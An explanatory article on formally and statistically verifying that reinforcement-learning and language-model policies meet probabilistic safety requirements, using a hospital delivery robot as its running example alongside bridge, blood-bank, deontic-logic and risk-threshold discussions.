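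The query had no step limit, so the 1.0 doesn't show that collisions are frequent. The hospital robot would produce the same result if it returned to "start" after each delivery and worked forever. Each delivery would still have only a 1 in 4,600 chance of ending in the ward, but over an endless series the probability of at least one entry would be 1. Under greedy execution, that probability would remain 0. An engineer who gets a result like Crazy Climber's should rerun the query with a step limit that matches the length of real use.

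In Freeway and Avoidance, the two modes gave the same results to the precision reported. The method does not guarantee that they will agree, and the only way to find out is to run both checks.

The state counts point to a more general problem for "never" requirements. In all three games, the chain for sampled execution had exactly as many states as the full environment model. This is expected because networks usually produce action probabilities with softmax, a function that gives every action a probability above zero (unless it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero). Such a policy can reach every state that any policy could reach, so it satisfies "never enters the ward" only if no policy can reach the ward, and more training won't change that. To verify a "never" requirement for such a network, the hospital has to use greedy execution or remove the dangerous actions.

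Building the chains took nearly all the time in these checks, because the program has to query the network in every state. Without a policy, Storm built and checked the full Crazy Climber model in 0.4 seconds.

### The best and worst that any policy could do

A violation probability is easier to judge next to the range that is possible in the same environment. Model checkers can compute the minimum over all policies by choosing the best action in every state:

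$$x_s = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{s'}.$$

Replacing min with max gives the worst case. The calculation also covers policies that use memory or chance, because policies that use neither are enough to attain the best and worst probabilities of reaching a state (Gross et al., 2026, *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*).

For the hospital, the minimum is 0, from always going "long", and the maximum is 1/46, from always going "short". If the hospital tolerated a risk of 0.03, every policy would comply and the network wouldn't need to be checked. With a limit of 0.001, only some policies comply, so the check is necessary.

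Suppose builders close the bypass. Every robot must then go past the door, and the minimum rises to 1/46, so no policy can meet a limit of 0.001. The hospital has to change something else, perhaps by keeping the ward door shut during deliveries, or accept a weaker requirement. An engineer who hadn't computed the minimum could spend months trying to train a policy to meet the original limit.

In Frozen Lake, a standard test problem, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with four holes. Each move has a two-in-three chance of going sideways instead of in the chosen direction. Gross reports that the best possible probability of reaching the goal is 0.822, so no policy can meet even a requirement of 0.9.

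Each minimum or maximum is the answer to one query, and two requirements that are achievable separately may conflict. For example, a blood bank can avoid overfilling its shelves by never ordering blood, but it will soon run out. To find out whether one policy can satisfy both requirements, the engineer has to include both in one query.

The calculation also needs the whole environment model, including the parts that the trained policy never reaches. It can therefore be infeasible even when checking the policy is feasible.

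### Bridges, blood platelets and written networks

Gross's bridge study applies all of this to a safety problem outside games. The model has three bridges, each with a condition from 9 (excellent) down to 0 (failed), and a shared budget that refills every four years. Each year the policy chooses no action, minor repairs, major repairs or replacement for each bridge. The policy is a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained to keep the bridges standing for 20 years at low cost.

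COOL-MC computed a probability of 0.0355 that some bridge fails within the 20 years and a probability of 0.119 that some bridge becomes critical (a condition of 2 or lower). The chain for the failure query had 27,856 states and about 227,000 transitions, compared with 156,579 states and nearly 51 million transitions in the full model. The check took 51 seconds.

The minimum failure probability over all policies is 0, so the model allows a policy that never lets a bridge fail. The trained policy lets one fail in 3.5% of attempts, or about one in 28. Gross calls this slightly above the minimum, which seems to understate the difference. The figures are weak evidence about real bridges because the deterioration rates are artificial, as Gross makes clear. But they show that the failures result from what the network learned, not from the budget.

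To find out what caused some of the risk, Gross then changed the network's input so that every year looked like one of the last four in the plan, and checked the policy again in the unchanged environment. The failure probability rose to 0.075. This suggests that the policy cuts back on maintenance near the end of the plan because failures after year 20 don't affect the reward. A formula about failure within 20 years can't detect this problem, since it also ignores later failures. An authority that cares about people who use the bridges after year 20 should add a requirement on the bridges' condition at the end of the plan.

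*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) also examines a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within about five days. The model is based on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands, and its state includes the day of the week and the stock at each remaining shelf life. Training penalized shortages five times as heavily as waste. Over 200 steps, or 100 days, the trained policy runs out of platelets with probability 0.029 and fills its storage completely with probability 0.011. The lowest achievable stockout probability is about 3 in 10 billion, so here too almost all of the stockout risk comes from the learned policy.

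An "until" query then gave a probability of 0.015 that the stock stays at five units or more right up to the moment it runs out. About half of all stockouts therefore come without a low-stock period in which staff could step in. Two policies with the same stockout probability could differ greatly in how often this happens, and average cost would not show the difference.

The platelet policy's chain has 5,209 states, compared with about 1.7 million in the full model. The reduction for the bridges is smaller. Gross trained both policies with PPO, which learns action probabilities, but defined the policy as one that picks a single action in each state, so the results describe greedy execution. If the policies sampled their actions instead, the chains could be far larger, and the violation probabilities could differ, as they did in Crazy Climber.

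A policy can choose good actions in almost every state and still violate the property, so the chain still has to be checked. The first version of the taxi network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states in the dataset, but it satisfied the fuel-reserve requirement with probability 1. This was possible because the dataset included many states that the taxi never visits. After the language model's edits, accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of satisfying the requirement fell to 0. The remaining errors covered at most about 110 states, but the taxi evidently reached some of them.

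One round of feedback from COOL-MC was enough to repair the one network that violated its requirement. The feedback consisted of the computed probability, a sample of up to 200 reachable states with the action chosen in each, and one simulated run, but it didn't mark the states that caused the violation. The other 23 networks met their requirement as first written, so the study gives much stronger evidence that the checker catches broken policies than that its feedback reliably repairs them.

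### Where exact checking stops

COOL-MC needs a finite model with discrete states and actions. A robot whose position is a pair of real numbers has infinitely many states, so an engineer has to build a finite abstraction first and then check whether the result also holds for the robot. The size of the network matters much less because COOL-MC uses only the network's outputs, so it can check a network with thousands of neurons as long as the environment is small.

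The policy must also be memoryless. If the robot's network keeps a running summary of what it has seen, the robot can act differently on different visits to the same location, so the state has to include the summary. This is easy when the summary is a flag that records consent, but exact checking becomes infeasible when it is the hundreds of real numbers inside a recurrent network.

The number of states is usually the practical limit. In the bridge model, one more bridge would multiply the number of possible combinations of conditions by 10 and the number of joint actions by 4. Building only the reachable states makes larger models feasible, but not much larger if the policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

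Finally, someone has to write the model. Many agents learn in a simulator that produces a next state on request but doesn't list every possible next state with its probability. Gross and Spieker therefore checked simplified versions of the Atari games. In their Freeway, the chicken stays in the middle column and the picture has fewer pixels. The probability of 0.7 is exact only for this version.

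### Language models as policies

The same procedure works when the policy is a language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, turned each state into a written prompt, sent it to the model, and converted the reply into an action. COOL-MC then built the chain as usual. The result applies to the prompt, the language model and the conversion rule together, so rewording the prompt requires a new check.

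The experiments used five small open models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. On Frozen Lake, four of the five fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, a version of Mistral, never fell in. Its chain had four states and ten transitions, which matches a policy that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top row. It satisfies the property "never falls into the water" because it never tries to reach the goal.

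The poor scores are weak evidence about newer models. In Gross's 2026 study, two much larger language models wrote networks for Frozen Lake, and all six networks reached the goal with the best possible probability of 0.822. The method's own obstacles are more lasting. One small model that reasons at length before answering took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake, and it hit the five-hour time limit on a simplified stock market.

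Randomness is another obstacle. The researchers fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. A language model ordinarily samples its replies, so the fixed-seed result describes one of many policies it might follow. Checking sampled execution would require the probability of each action, but the researchers' software didn't provide the underlying word probabilities.

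*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a chain whose states are strings of text. Each transition adds a token, a word or part of a word. To keep the chain finite and small, the program follows only the most likely tokens. In most experiments, it selects tokens until they cover 80% or 90% of the probability or reach a fixed number. The remaining tokens lead to a dead-end state. For five tokens from Mistral-7B, the chain still had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours.

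The dead ends are a serious weakness when checking a "never" requirement. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep only about a third ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), and the calculation treats the other two thirds as free of violations. The result is a lower bound on the violation probability, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. In one comparison, following more tokens raised the probability of a male-gendered continuation from 0.004 to 0.005. A result of zero would mean only that the most likely continuations contained no violations. Counting every dead end as a violation would give a valid upper bound, but usually one too high to be useful.

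Exact computation is further off still for agents that browse, run code and call other programs. Their next action depends on a long history, and nobody has a complete list of the states their environment can enter. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (August 2026), a survey, found that none of the studies it included applied PRISM-style PCTL model checking to such agents' plans. It describes the extension as feasible and gives the example of requiring that the probability of an agent accessing data without prior authentication be less than 0.01. The systems ProbGuard and AgentGuard learn a Markov model from the agent's observed behavior. A checker can then compute an exact probability for the learned model, but how well that model matches the agent depends on the recorded runs.

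## Obligations that hold with a given probability

Model checking shows that the hospital robot enters the ward in about 1 of 4,600 deliveries, but not whether its reward favors staying out. Deontic logic can express this difference because it separates what an agent does from what it ought to do. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) introduced Expected Act Utilitarianism, a deontic logic for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas extended it from single actions to whole policies in 2024.

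### What an agent ought to do

The logic adds two operators to PCTL. The first means that an agent "sees to it that" a statement A is true, so that its choice guarantees A however chance turns out. The second, written ⊗, means that the agent ought to see to it that A. The statement can itself be a bound on a probability. The obligation to keep the risk of entering the ward at or below 1 in 1,000 is

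$$\otimes[\alpha\ \textit{s-stit}: P_{\le 0.001}(F\ \textit{ward})],$$

where α is the robot and "s-stit" is short for "strategically sees to it that".

An agent's obligations come from its reward. In the 2022 version, an agent ought to bring about A if every action that is optimal now, meaning that it has the highest expected return, guarantees A. This definition ignores what the agent will do later. Suppose the robot could turn back at the bypass and go past the ward. Choosing "long" would then not guarantee that it avoids the ward, even if turning back were suboptimal. The 2024 version assumes that the agent keeps choosing optimally. An agent ought to bring about A if every optimal strategy guarantees A, where an optimal strategy is a policy that picks an optimal action at every point.

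It follows that "ought" implies "can", since an optimal strategy is one the agent could follow. If builders close the bypass, no policy keeps the risk to 0.001, so the robot is no longer obliged to keep it that low.

The optimal route depends on the reward. Suppose that, without discounting, the robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for taking the short way or 3 for taking the long way. One trip in 46 by the short way ends in the ward, so the short way has an expected return of 10 × 45/46 − 1, or about 8.8 points, compared with 7 for the long way. If the robot also loses 100 points for entering the ward, the expected return of the short way falls to about 6.6, and the long way becomes optimal.

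| Policy | Violation probability | At most 0.001? | Never? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, no penalty for the ward | 1/46 | no | no |
| Optimal, penalty of 100 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Trained, sampled execution | 1/4,600 | yes | no |

The first two rows show what the robot ought to do under each reward, and the last shows what it does. With the penalty, the robot ought never to enter the ward, but it sometimes does. Without the penalty, it has no obligation to keep the risk to 0.001, but it does so anyway.

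The checking algorithm from 2024 has three steps:

1. It finds an optimal policy by value iteration, applied here to expected reward instead of to a probability.
2. It deletes every transition that belongs to an action the optimal policy doesn't choose.
3. It passes the remaining Markov chain to Storm, which checks the PCTL formula.

The algorithm assumes there is only one optimal policy and uses a tie-breaking rule to pick one if there are several. This can give the wrong answer. With a penalty of exactly 82 points, both routes are worth 7 points. The robot then has no obligation to avoid the ward under the definition, because one of its optimal policies goes past the ward. But if the rule picks "long", the algorithm returns "true". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the algorithm could be modified to return "true" only if all optimal policies satisfy the formula.

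They tested the algorithm's speed on a model of cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The model had 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions. Checking an obligation took about 20 to 25 seconds on an old laptop processor. Checking whether any strategy could ensure the same formula took roughly 47 to 63 seconds, probably because the checker had to handle the full model instead of the optimal policy's chain, which had fewer than 200,000 transitions. The test measured only how the algorithm handles a large model, since the formulas concerned the pole's angle and the cart's position rather than ethical properties.

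### Changing a policy that falls short

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the logic mainly on a drone that carries biohazardous material past a playground in a small grid world. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. Because of the wind, no policy can avoid the playground with probability above 0.998. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas required a probability of at least 0.75. The policy that maximizes reward avoids the playground with probability near 0, so under this reward the drone has no obligation to avoid it.

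The researchers then changed the policy but not the reward. They computed how a small change in each action probability would affect the probability of avoiding the playground and the expected reward. Their most successful method raised the probability of avoiding the playground whenever it was below 0.75, and raised the expected reward whenever that probability was above 0.75. The expected reward fell from a maximum of 142 to almost 120. Another method, which followed the average of the directions that improved each quantity, raised the probability of avoiding the playground to nearly 1, but the expected reward fell to just under 110. Raising the probability from 0.75 to nearly 1 therefore reduced the expected reward by only about 10 more points. This further loss seems worth accepting, because a requirement of 0.75 allows the drone to carry its cargo over children on one flight in four.

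A further experiment tested whether a shield could replace such changes. In 24 random grid worlds, agents had to avoid "coin" squares with a probability above 0.75, although coins earned reward. One group trained with a shield and optimized only for reward. The shield kept these agents away from the coins during training, but they didn't learn to avoid them. When the researchers evaluated their policies without the shield, the average probability of compliance fell below 0.2.

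Makarova and Abbas search for a compliant policy with a variant of policy improvement, a classic algorithm that revises a policy one state at a time. It starts from a policy that satisfies the PCTL constraint. In each state, it discards actions whose probability of satisfying the formula from that state is below the limit, then picks the most rewarding of the rest. They prove that the algorithm stops at a local optimum, a policy that no single permissible change can improve. This policy can be far from the best. In a model with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of about 26, while the best compliant policy had a value of about 79. Adding random exploration helped, though on a harder formula at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

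The proof also relies on the claim that each revision keeps the policy within the constraint, but the test in the printed algorithm doesn't seem strong enough to ensure this. Suppose the required probability of success is at least 0.4, and the agent can succeed only by reaching a second state, which it does with probability 0.5. If it always succeeds from there, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.5. Switching to an action in the second state that succeeds with probability 0.4 passes the test, but lowers the probability for the whole run to 0.2. Makarova and Abbas verified the final policies in their experiments, and others who use the algorithm should too.

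### Where the "ought" comes from

Deriving an agent's obligations from its own reward may seem backwards, because a badly designed reward produces bad obligations. Without a penalty for entering the ward, the hospital robot has no obligation to stay out. It even "ought" to go past the ward door, because its optimal policy does so with probability 1.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reply that a reward already contains ethical and social values, but in a form that people can't easily read. Deriving obligations from it makes those values explicit. They add that the logic has "utilitarian" in its name only because it evaluates the utility of possible histories, and that it isn't committed to any ethical framework. An "ought" in this logic therefore describes what the reward favors and is not a moral judgment. In one of their examples, a designer checks that a nurse robot is obligated to help a patient,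 and is surprised to find that in some cases it is also obligated to speed away afterwards.

Since an agent can have thousands of obligations, most of them trivial, they also built a tool that learns which ones a designer finds interesting. Four graduate students gave its suggestions an average score of 66 out of 100, compared with 13 for random obligations. The study was very small and its grid world had no ethical content, but it supports using the logic to find mistakes in a reward.

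The logic is harder to interpret when the obligation comes from outside, as in the playground case. The researchers changed the drone's policy but not its reward, so by the definition the drone still has no obligation to avoid the playground, even though its new policy meets the requirement. Makarova and Abbas deal with this by assuming an implicit second reward for the norms. An agent that meets its obligations acts optimally with respect to that reward.

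They also acknowledge a possible circularity. If no reward for individual steps can capture a norm, someone has to decide which whole histories are best. That decision seems to require stating the norm in logic first, so deriving the statement from a reward would add nothing. For verification, this is a reason to treat the PCTL formula as the requirement and use the ⊗ operator to test whether the reward supports it.

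A more practical problem is that the algorithm checks an optimal policy that it computes itself, not the network that training produced. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas justify this on the grounds that agents in reinforcement learning are usually meant to follow their optimal policy forever. They also describe the type of model used for cart-pole as an accurate abstraction of neural policies. But the 2025 paper says that an agent meets its obligation if it is in fact acting optimally. A trained network is often not optimal, and the algorithm does not measure how far it is from optimal.

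The remedy is to check both the optimal policy and the chain induced by the trained network. If only the optimal policy complies, the reward is sound but training has fallen short, so more training may help. If only the trained policy complies, the result is fragile. With no penalty, for example, the hospital robot takes the long way 99% of the time although its reward favors the short way, so further training on the same reward would probably make it less safe.

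### When the agent has already broken a rule

A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when an agent has failed to meet another obligation. In the example given by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet isn't full, the agent ought to ensure that an order goes out next. In symbols,

$$\otimes[\alpha\ \textit{s-stit}: A] \wedge \neg A \Rightarrow \otimes[\alpha\ \textit{s-stit}: X B],$$

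where A is the original duty and B is the response.

The researchers tested a case of this kind on the drone. When a checkpoint has a high reward, the drone ought to reach it on its next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If the wind pushes the drone north toward the playground instead, it ought to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6 and try again. The researchers forced the drone north and tested the second obligation from there.

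It is important to start the check from the violation. Under greedy execution, the hospital robot's chain doesn't contain the ward, so any formula of the form "whenever the robot is in the ward, it leaves and calls a nurse" is true of every run, even if the network would choose a harmful action there. A check that begins in the ward would reveal that action. The hospital model would first need some actions in the ward, because runs currently end there.

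### Whether a prohibition allows any risk

Under a limit of 1 in 1,000, intrusions are acceptable if they are rare enough. Someone who thinks a robot must never enter a private room uninvited may object that this isn't a prohibition at all.

We can judge a choice by its outcome or by its risk, given what the chooser knew. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which a doctor can prescribe one of three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Drug A is almost certainly not the best of the three, but it is the sensible choice given what the doctor knows. When we check a policy against a probability bound, we likewise judge it by its risk,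 not by the outcome of a single run.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers to the question of how much risk an absolute prohibition allows. If it allows none, it forbids almost every act, since almost any act might turn out to be of the prohibited kind. If it forbids only acts that are certain to violate it, it almost never applies. The third answer is a threshold probability of violation, above which no benefit can justify the act.

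Zero tolerance is more practical for a policy in a model than for a person, since a graph search can show that a risk is exactly zero. The hospital can also apply the absolute rule to the robot's choices, for instance by requiring that it never choose "short", and set a probability limit for what happens by accident. But the trained policy fails both absolute rules under sampled execution, so the hospital would have to change the policy or accept a threshold.

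Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a now well-known problem for thresholds. In the form that Huemer gives it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Acts of a certain kind are wrong whatever their benefits.
2. If it is uncertain whether an act is of that kind, the act is wrong when the risk is above a threshold t. Below t, large enough benefits can justify it.
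3. Two acts each carry a risk just below t, and each has large enough benefits whether or not the agent does the other. By premise 2, each is permissible whether or not the agent does the other.
4. The chance that at least one of them is of the wrong kind is above t. By premise 2, doing both is wrong.
5. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not the agent does the other, then doing both is permissible.

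Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. The phrase "whether or not" excludes cases where the acts interfere. Cutting the red wire may defuse a bomb, and so may cutting the blue wire, but cutting both sets it off. Two deliveries by a robot don't interfere in this way.

Suppose the hospital has ten robots that all follow the trained policy and make 20 deliveries each per day. With t at 0.001, a single delivery passes easily. If the deliveries are independent, four of them together still pass, with a risk of about 0.0009, but five do not. Over the day's 200 deliveries, the risk of at least one intrusion is

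$$1 - (1 - 1/4600)^{200} \approx 0.043,$$

or 4.3%, which is 43 times the limit. Every delivery is permissible, but the day's work is not.

Expected Act Utilitarianism allows obligations to be combined, so if a robot ought to ensure A and ought to ensure B, it ought to ensure both. When A and B are limits on the risk of two separate deliveries, the combined obligation is to keep each risk within its limit. This doesn't set a limit on the risk that at least one delivery goes wrong, so the designer has to write a separate formula limiting that risk for the whole day.

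### Deliveries, days and patients

One solution is to apply the limit to whole sequences of acts. A delivery is then permissible only if the total risk stays below t, so premise 3 fails. The hospital would have to choose a unit longer than a single delivery, and its choice would greatly affect how often the policy may go past the ward.

| Limit of 0.001 applies to | Deliveries | Risk under the trained policy | Highest permissible rate of "short" |
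|---|---|---|---|
| one delivery | 1 | 0.0002 | 1 in 22 |
| one day | 200 | 0.043 | 1 in 4,300 |
| one year | 73,000 | almost 1 | 1 in 1.6 million |

The trained policy chooses "short" once in 100 deliveries, so it passes only in the first row.

Huemer objects that a limit on the whole sequence would rule out any criminal justice system in a large society. Even if courts convict people only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, they will almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials. It is also unclear whose acts count toward the limit. If each agent answers only for its own acts, a juror who has already convicted one doubtful defendant needs stronger evidence against the next. Similarly, if each robot had its own daily limit, the hospital could stay within the rules by buying 50 robots and sending each on four deliveries. A limit on sequences therefore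 has to cover every agent that runs the policy.

Another reply is to count risks separately for each person. Huemer refers to a 2008 response by Aboodi and colleagues, which defends thresholds for prohibitions that rest on what an individual has a right to object to. A patient can object to the risk that a robot enters her own room, but the risks to other patients don't add to her complaint. Suppose there are 50 private wards with one patient each, and four of the 200 deliveries pass each ward. Each patient's risk for the day is then about 0.0009, which is within the limit, although the chance of an intrusion somewhere is still 4.3%.

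This makes the patient's stay a natural unit for measuring risk. A patient who stays for ten days faces 40 such deliveries and a risk of about 0.009, nine times the limit. As Huemer points out, the paradox arises again whenever several acts put the same person at risk.

His stronger objection is that per-person limits can favor terrible choices. A 10% limit would forbid a soldier to shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but would allow him to destroy one of ten cities at random, since each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10%. Similarly, if the hospital robot entered one randomly chosen patient's room every night, each of 2,000 patients would face a nightly risk of 0.0005. The robot would satisfy a nightly limit of 0.001 per patient but still intrude on someone every night. The hospital therefore needs a limit on total intrusions as well as a limit per patient.

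In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can answer the critics with orthodox expected utility theory, which weighs each outcome's value by its probability. A simple way to combine the two is to cap the total value of the lesser good. Suppose that all deliveries together, however many, are worth less than 1 point, and that one intrusion subtracts 1,000. No number of deliveries can then justify an intrusion that is certain to happen, but deliveries worth half a point can justify up to a 1 in 2,000 risk of one.

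On this account, the benefit of another delivery depends on how many the robots have already made, so premise 3 fails again. The benefits and risks have to be added up over the whole period of service before anyone can compare them. At 1 in 4,600 per delivery, even the full point could not justify more than four deliveries. The ceiling is also hard to defend, since the two-hundredth patient of the day needs medicine as much as the first.

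Huemer would give up the absolute prohibition. If an intrusion has a large but finite weight W, a probability p of intrusion has weight p × W. The choice of unit then doesn't matter, provided each delivery is worth the same. If one intrusion is as bad as 2,000 deliveries are good, the trained policy is acceptable whether it is judged over a day or a year, because it makes about 4,600 deliveries for each intrusion.

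This suggests limiting the expected number of intrusions across the hospital, which is useful even for someone who rejects Huemer's conclusion. The expected number is the sum of the risks of the individual deliveries, about 0.043 a day, or one intrusion every 23 days. Unlike the 4.3% risk of at least one intrusion, it can be calculated without assuming that the deliveries are independent. If a wet floor makes all of a day's deliveries riskier, intrusions will cluster on wet days, but the long-run average will still be the sum of the individual risks.

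### Choosing the number

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney describes a simpler worry about thresholds, that any particular value looks arbitrary. It is hard to see why an act should be fine when its probability of violating a constraint is 0.27 and strictly forbidden when it is 0.28. He proposes a threshold based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. In the simplest case, where the alternative is certainly permissible, this rules out an act once the probability that it violates a constraint reaches 0.5. That threshold is principled but far too high to protect hospital patients, because a robot with a 40% chance of entering the ward would pass.

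According to Makarova and Abbas, thresholds often come from the failure rates of a system's components and from a wider argument about what is acceptable where the system will operate. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas similarly want the threshold to come from a risk analysis that reflects how much risk stakeholders are willing to accept. The exact number is still partly arbitrary, since 0.001 and 0.0011 are equally defensible, but the analysis gives people a basis for debating it. It also involves the patients, who can judge better than the robot's designers how bad an intrusion is.

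Reporting only that a policy passes also hides information. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) criticizes rules that ignore any possibility below a probability threshold, because their advice depends on how someone divides up the world, and because they treat a small risk and a much smaller one alike. A PCTL bound has the same defects. A policy that fails when checked over a whole day can pass when each of the day's 200 deliveries is checked separately, and a policy that enters the ward once in 4,600 deliveries gets the same verdict as one that enters it once in 46 million. The hospital should therefore publish the computed probability and the number of deliveries it expects to make, so that patients can work out the risk over their own stay.

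## Estimating the probability of a violation from sampled runs

Without a list of states and transition probabilities, a hospital can still keep its robot's policy fixed, let the robot make deliveries, and count how often it enters the ward. Statistical verification uses that count to bound the violation probability at a stated confidence level. When the runs come from an executable model, researchers call this statistical model checking.

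A confidence of 95% means that if many engineers repeated the whole procedure with fresh runs, at least 95% of their bounds would be correct. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound if this guarantee holds whatever the true probability is. An engineer can't tell from a single result whether its bound is one of the incorrect ones.

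### From a count to a bound

Let $p$ be the violation probability and $\hat p$ the fraction of $n$ runs that violate the property. Hoeffding's inequality, known in this case as the Okamoto bound, states that $\hat p$ differs from $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to the permitted error $\delta$ gives the number of runs:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

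To estimate $p$ within 0.01 at 95% confidence, the engineer needs 18,445 runs. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the model, so the same number suffices whether the model has five states or five billion. Estimating $p$ within 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.84 million.

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful because it ignores the exact distribution of the count. The Clopper-Pearson bound uses it. After $k$ violations in $n$ runs, the upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

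$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ violations or fewer, which would be too low for any larger $p$. Budde and colleagues calculate that a Clopper-Pearson interval needs at most 9,701 runs to reach the precision for which Okamoto's bound requires 18,445. It needs the most runs when about half of them violate the property. When violations are rare, the same number of runs gives a much narrower interval.

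### What clean runs show

With no violations at all, the equation reduces to $(1-p)^n = \delta$, so at 95% confidence the upper bound is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is known as the rule of three. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) obtains the same bound through the scenario approach, a theory for deriving guarantees from sampled cases, and uses the bound to certify a base policy before adapting that policy to a new task.

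Suppose the hospital's ten robots, which together make 200 deliveries a day, complete 1,000 deliveries under sampled execution without entering the ward. The violation probability is then below 0.0030 at 95% confidence. (Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser bound of 0.039.) The true value is 1 in 4,600, and a policy with that value produces 1,000 clean runs about 80% of the time. The hospital would therefore probably see no violations in five days, but it couldn't rule out a violation probability more than ten times the true value, or show that the policy meets the limit of 0.001.

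Showing that takes 2,995 runs without a violation. The robot's policy does meet the limit, but it gets through that many deliveries without a violation only about half the time. A longer test that allows a few violations is less likely to reject the policy.

| Violations allowed | Runs needed to show at most 0.001 | Chance that the hospital's policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 52% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 72% |
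| 2 | 6,294 | 84% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 91% |

In each row, a policy just above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The longer tests are more likely to pass a policy that is within the limit, without being more likely to pass one that exceeds it.

Bounding the probability of a violation below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs without a violation, or 150 days of deliveries. The hospital's policy would almost never complete that many runs without a violation, because its violation probability is about twice that bound.

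Sampling cannot show that the probability of a violation is zero, because the upper bound $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ is positive for every number of runs $n$. Under greedy execution the robot never enters the ward, but a million deliveries without a violation would show only, with 95% confidence, that it enters on fewer than about 3 in a million deliveries. The graph search used in exact checking establishes that the probability is zero, provided the model is correct.

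### Stopping early

The engineer has to choose a row of the table before the test begins. Suppose she aims for 2,995 clean runs, sees a violation, and extends the test to 4,742 runs with one violation allowed, then to 6,294 with two, and so on for four stages. A policy just above the limit would pass at one of these stages about 11% of the time, even though the error rate of each stage alone is at most 5%.

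Some tools recompute the confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, a scheme that goes back to Chow and Robbins. Budde and colleagues show that this is unsound even if each interval is a Clopper-Pearson interval, because the width depends on the results so far. When violations are rare, the interval is narrowest when the runs so far have, by chance, included few of them, so the tool tends to stop when its estimate is too low.

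Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test avoids the problem. It compares two values of $p$ with a gap between them, for example 0.001 and 0.0005. After every run, the engineer updates the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{probability of the results so far if } p = 0.001}{\text{probability of the results so far if } p = 0.0005}.$$

$R$ starts at 1. Each run with a violation doubles it, and each run without one lowers it by about 0.05%. The policy passes if $R$ falls to 1/20 and fails if it rises to 20.

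If $p$ is 0.001, the average of $1/R$ stays at 1 no matter how many runs the engineer adds. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching 20. The 5% error probability therefore holds for the whole test, however often the engineer checks $R$.

With these settings, a policy passes after 5,987 runs without a violation, and each violation adds about 1,385 runs to that requirement. The hospital's policy would need about 8,600 runs on average. A fixed-size test that separates the same two values with the same error rates needs about 31,400 runs.

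The gap between 0.0005 and 0.001 is called the indifference region. A policy whose violation probability falls inside it may receive either verdict, so Budde and colleagues consider the test sound only if the user treats the gap as the margin of error. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) avoids the gap by sampling until the confidence interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold. It assumes that the probability isn't exactly equal to the threshold, because if it were, no amount of sampling would settle the question.

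An engineer who wants to look only a few times can divide the permitted error among the looks. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) does this for successive batches of policies, giving each batch a fixed share of the remaining error. If the first look at the hospital robot gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, the total never exceeds 5%, however many looks follow. The first look then requires 3,688 clean runs instead of 2,995. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) concerns a related tool, a series of intervals that are all valid together as the sample grows.

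### Which tools keep their promise

The textbook confidence interval, named after Wald but separate from his sequential test, is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. After a thousand runs without a violation, $\hat p$ is 0 and the interval contains only 0. The hospital's policy produces such a record 80% of the time, so a nominal 95% interval would miss the true violation probability in at least 80% of thousand-run tests.

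The formula rests on the central limit theorem, which describes the limit of infinitely many runs. For any finite number of runs it can be badly wrong, especially when $p$ is near 0 or 1, as it is for ethical requirements that something never happen. The Wilson interval and several other popular alternatives often do better, but they also lack a guarantee that holds for every $p$.

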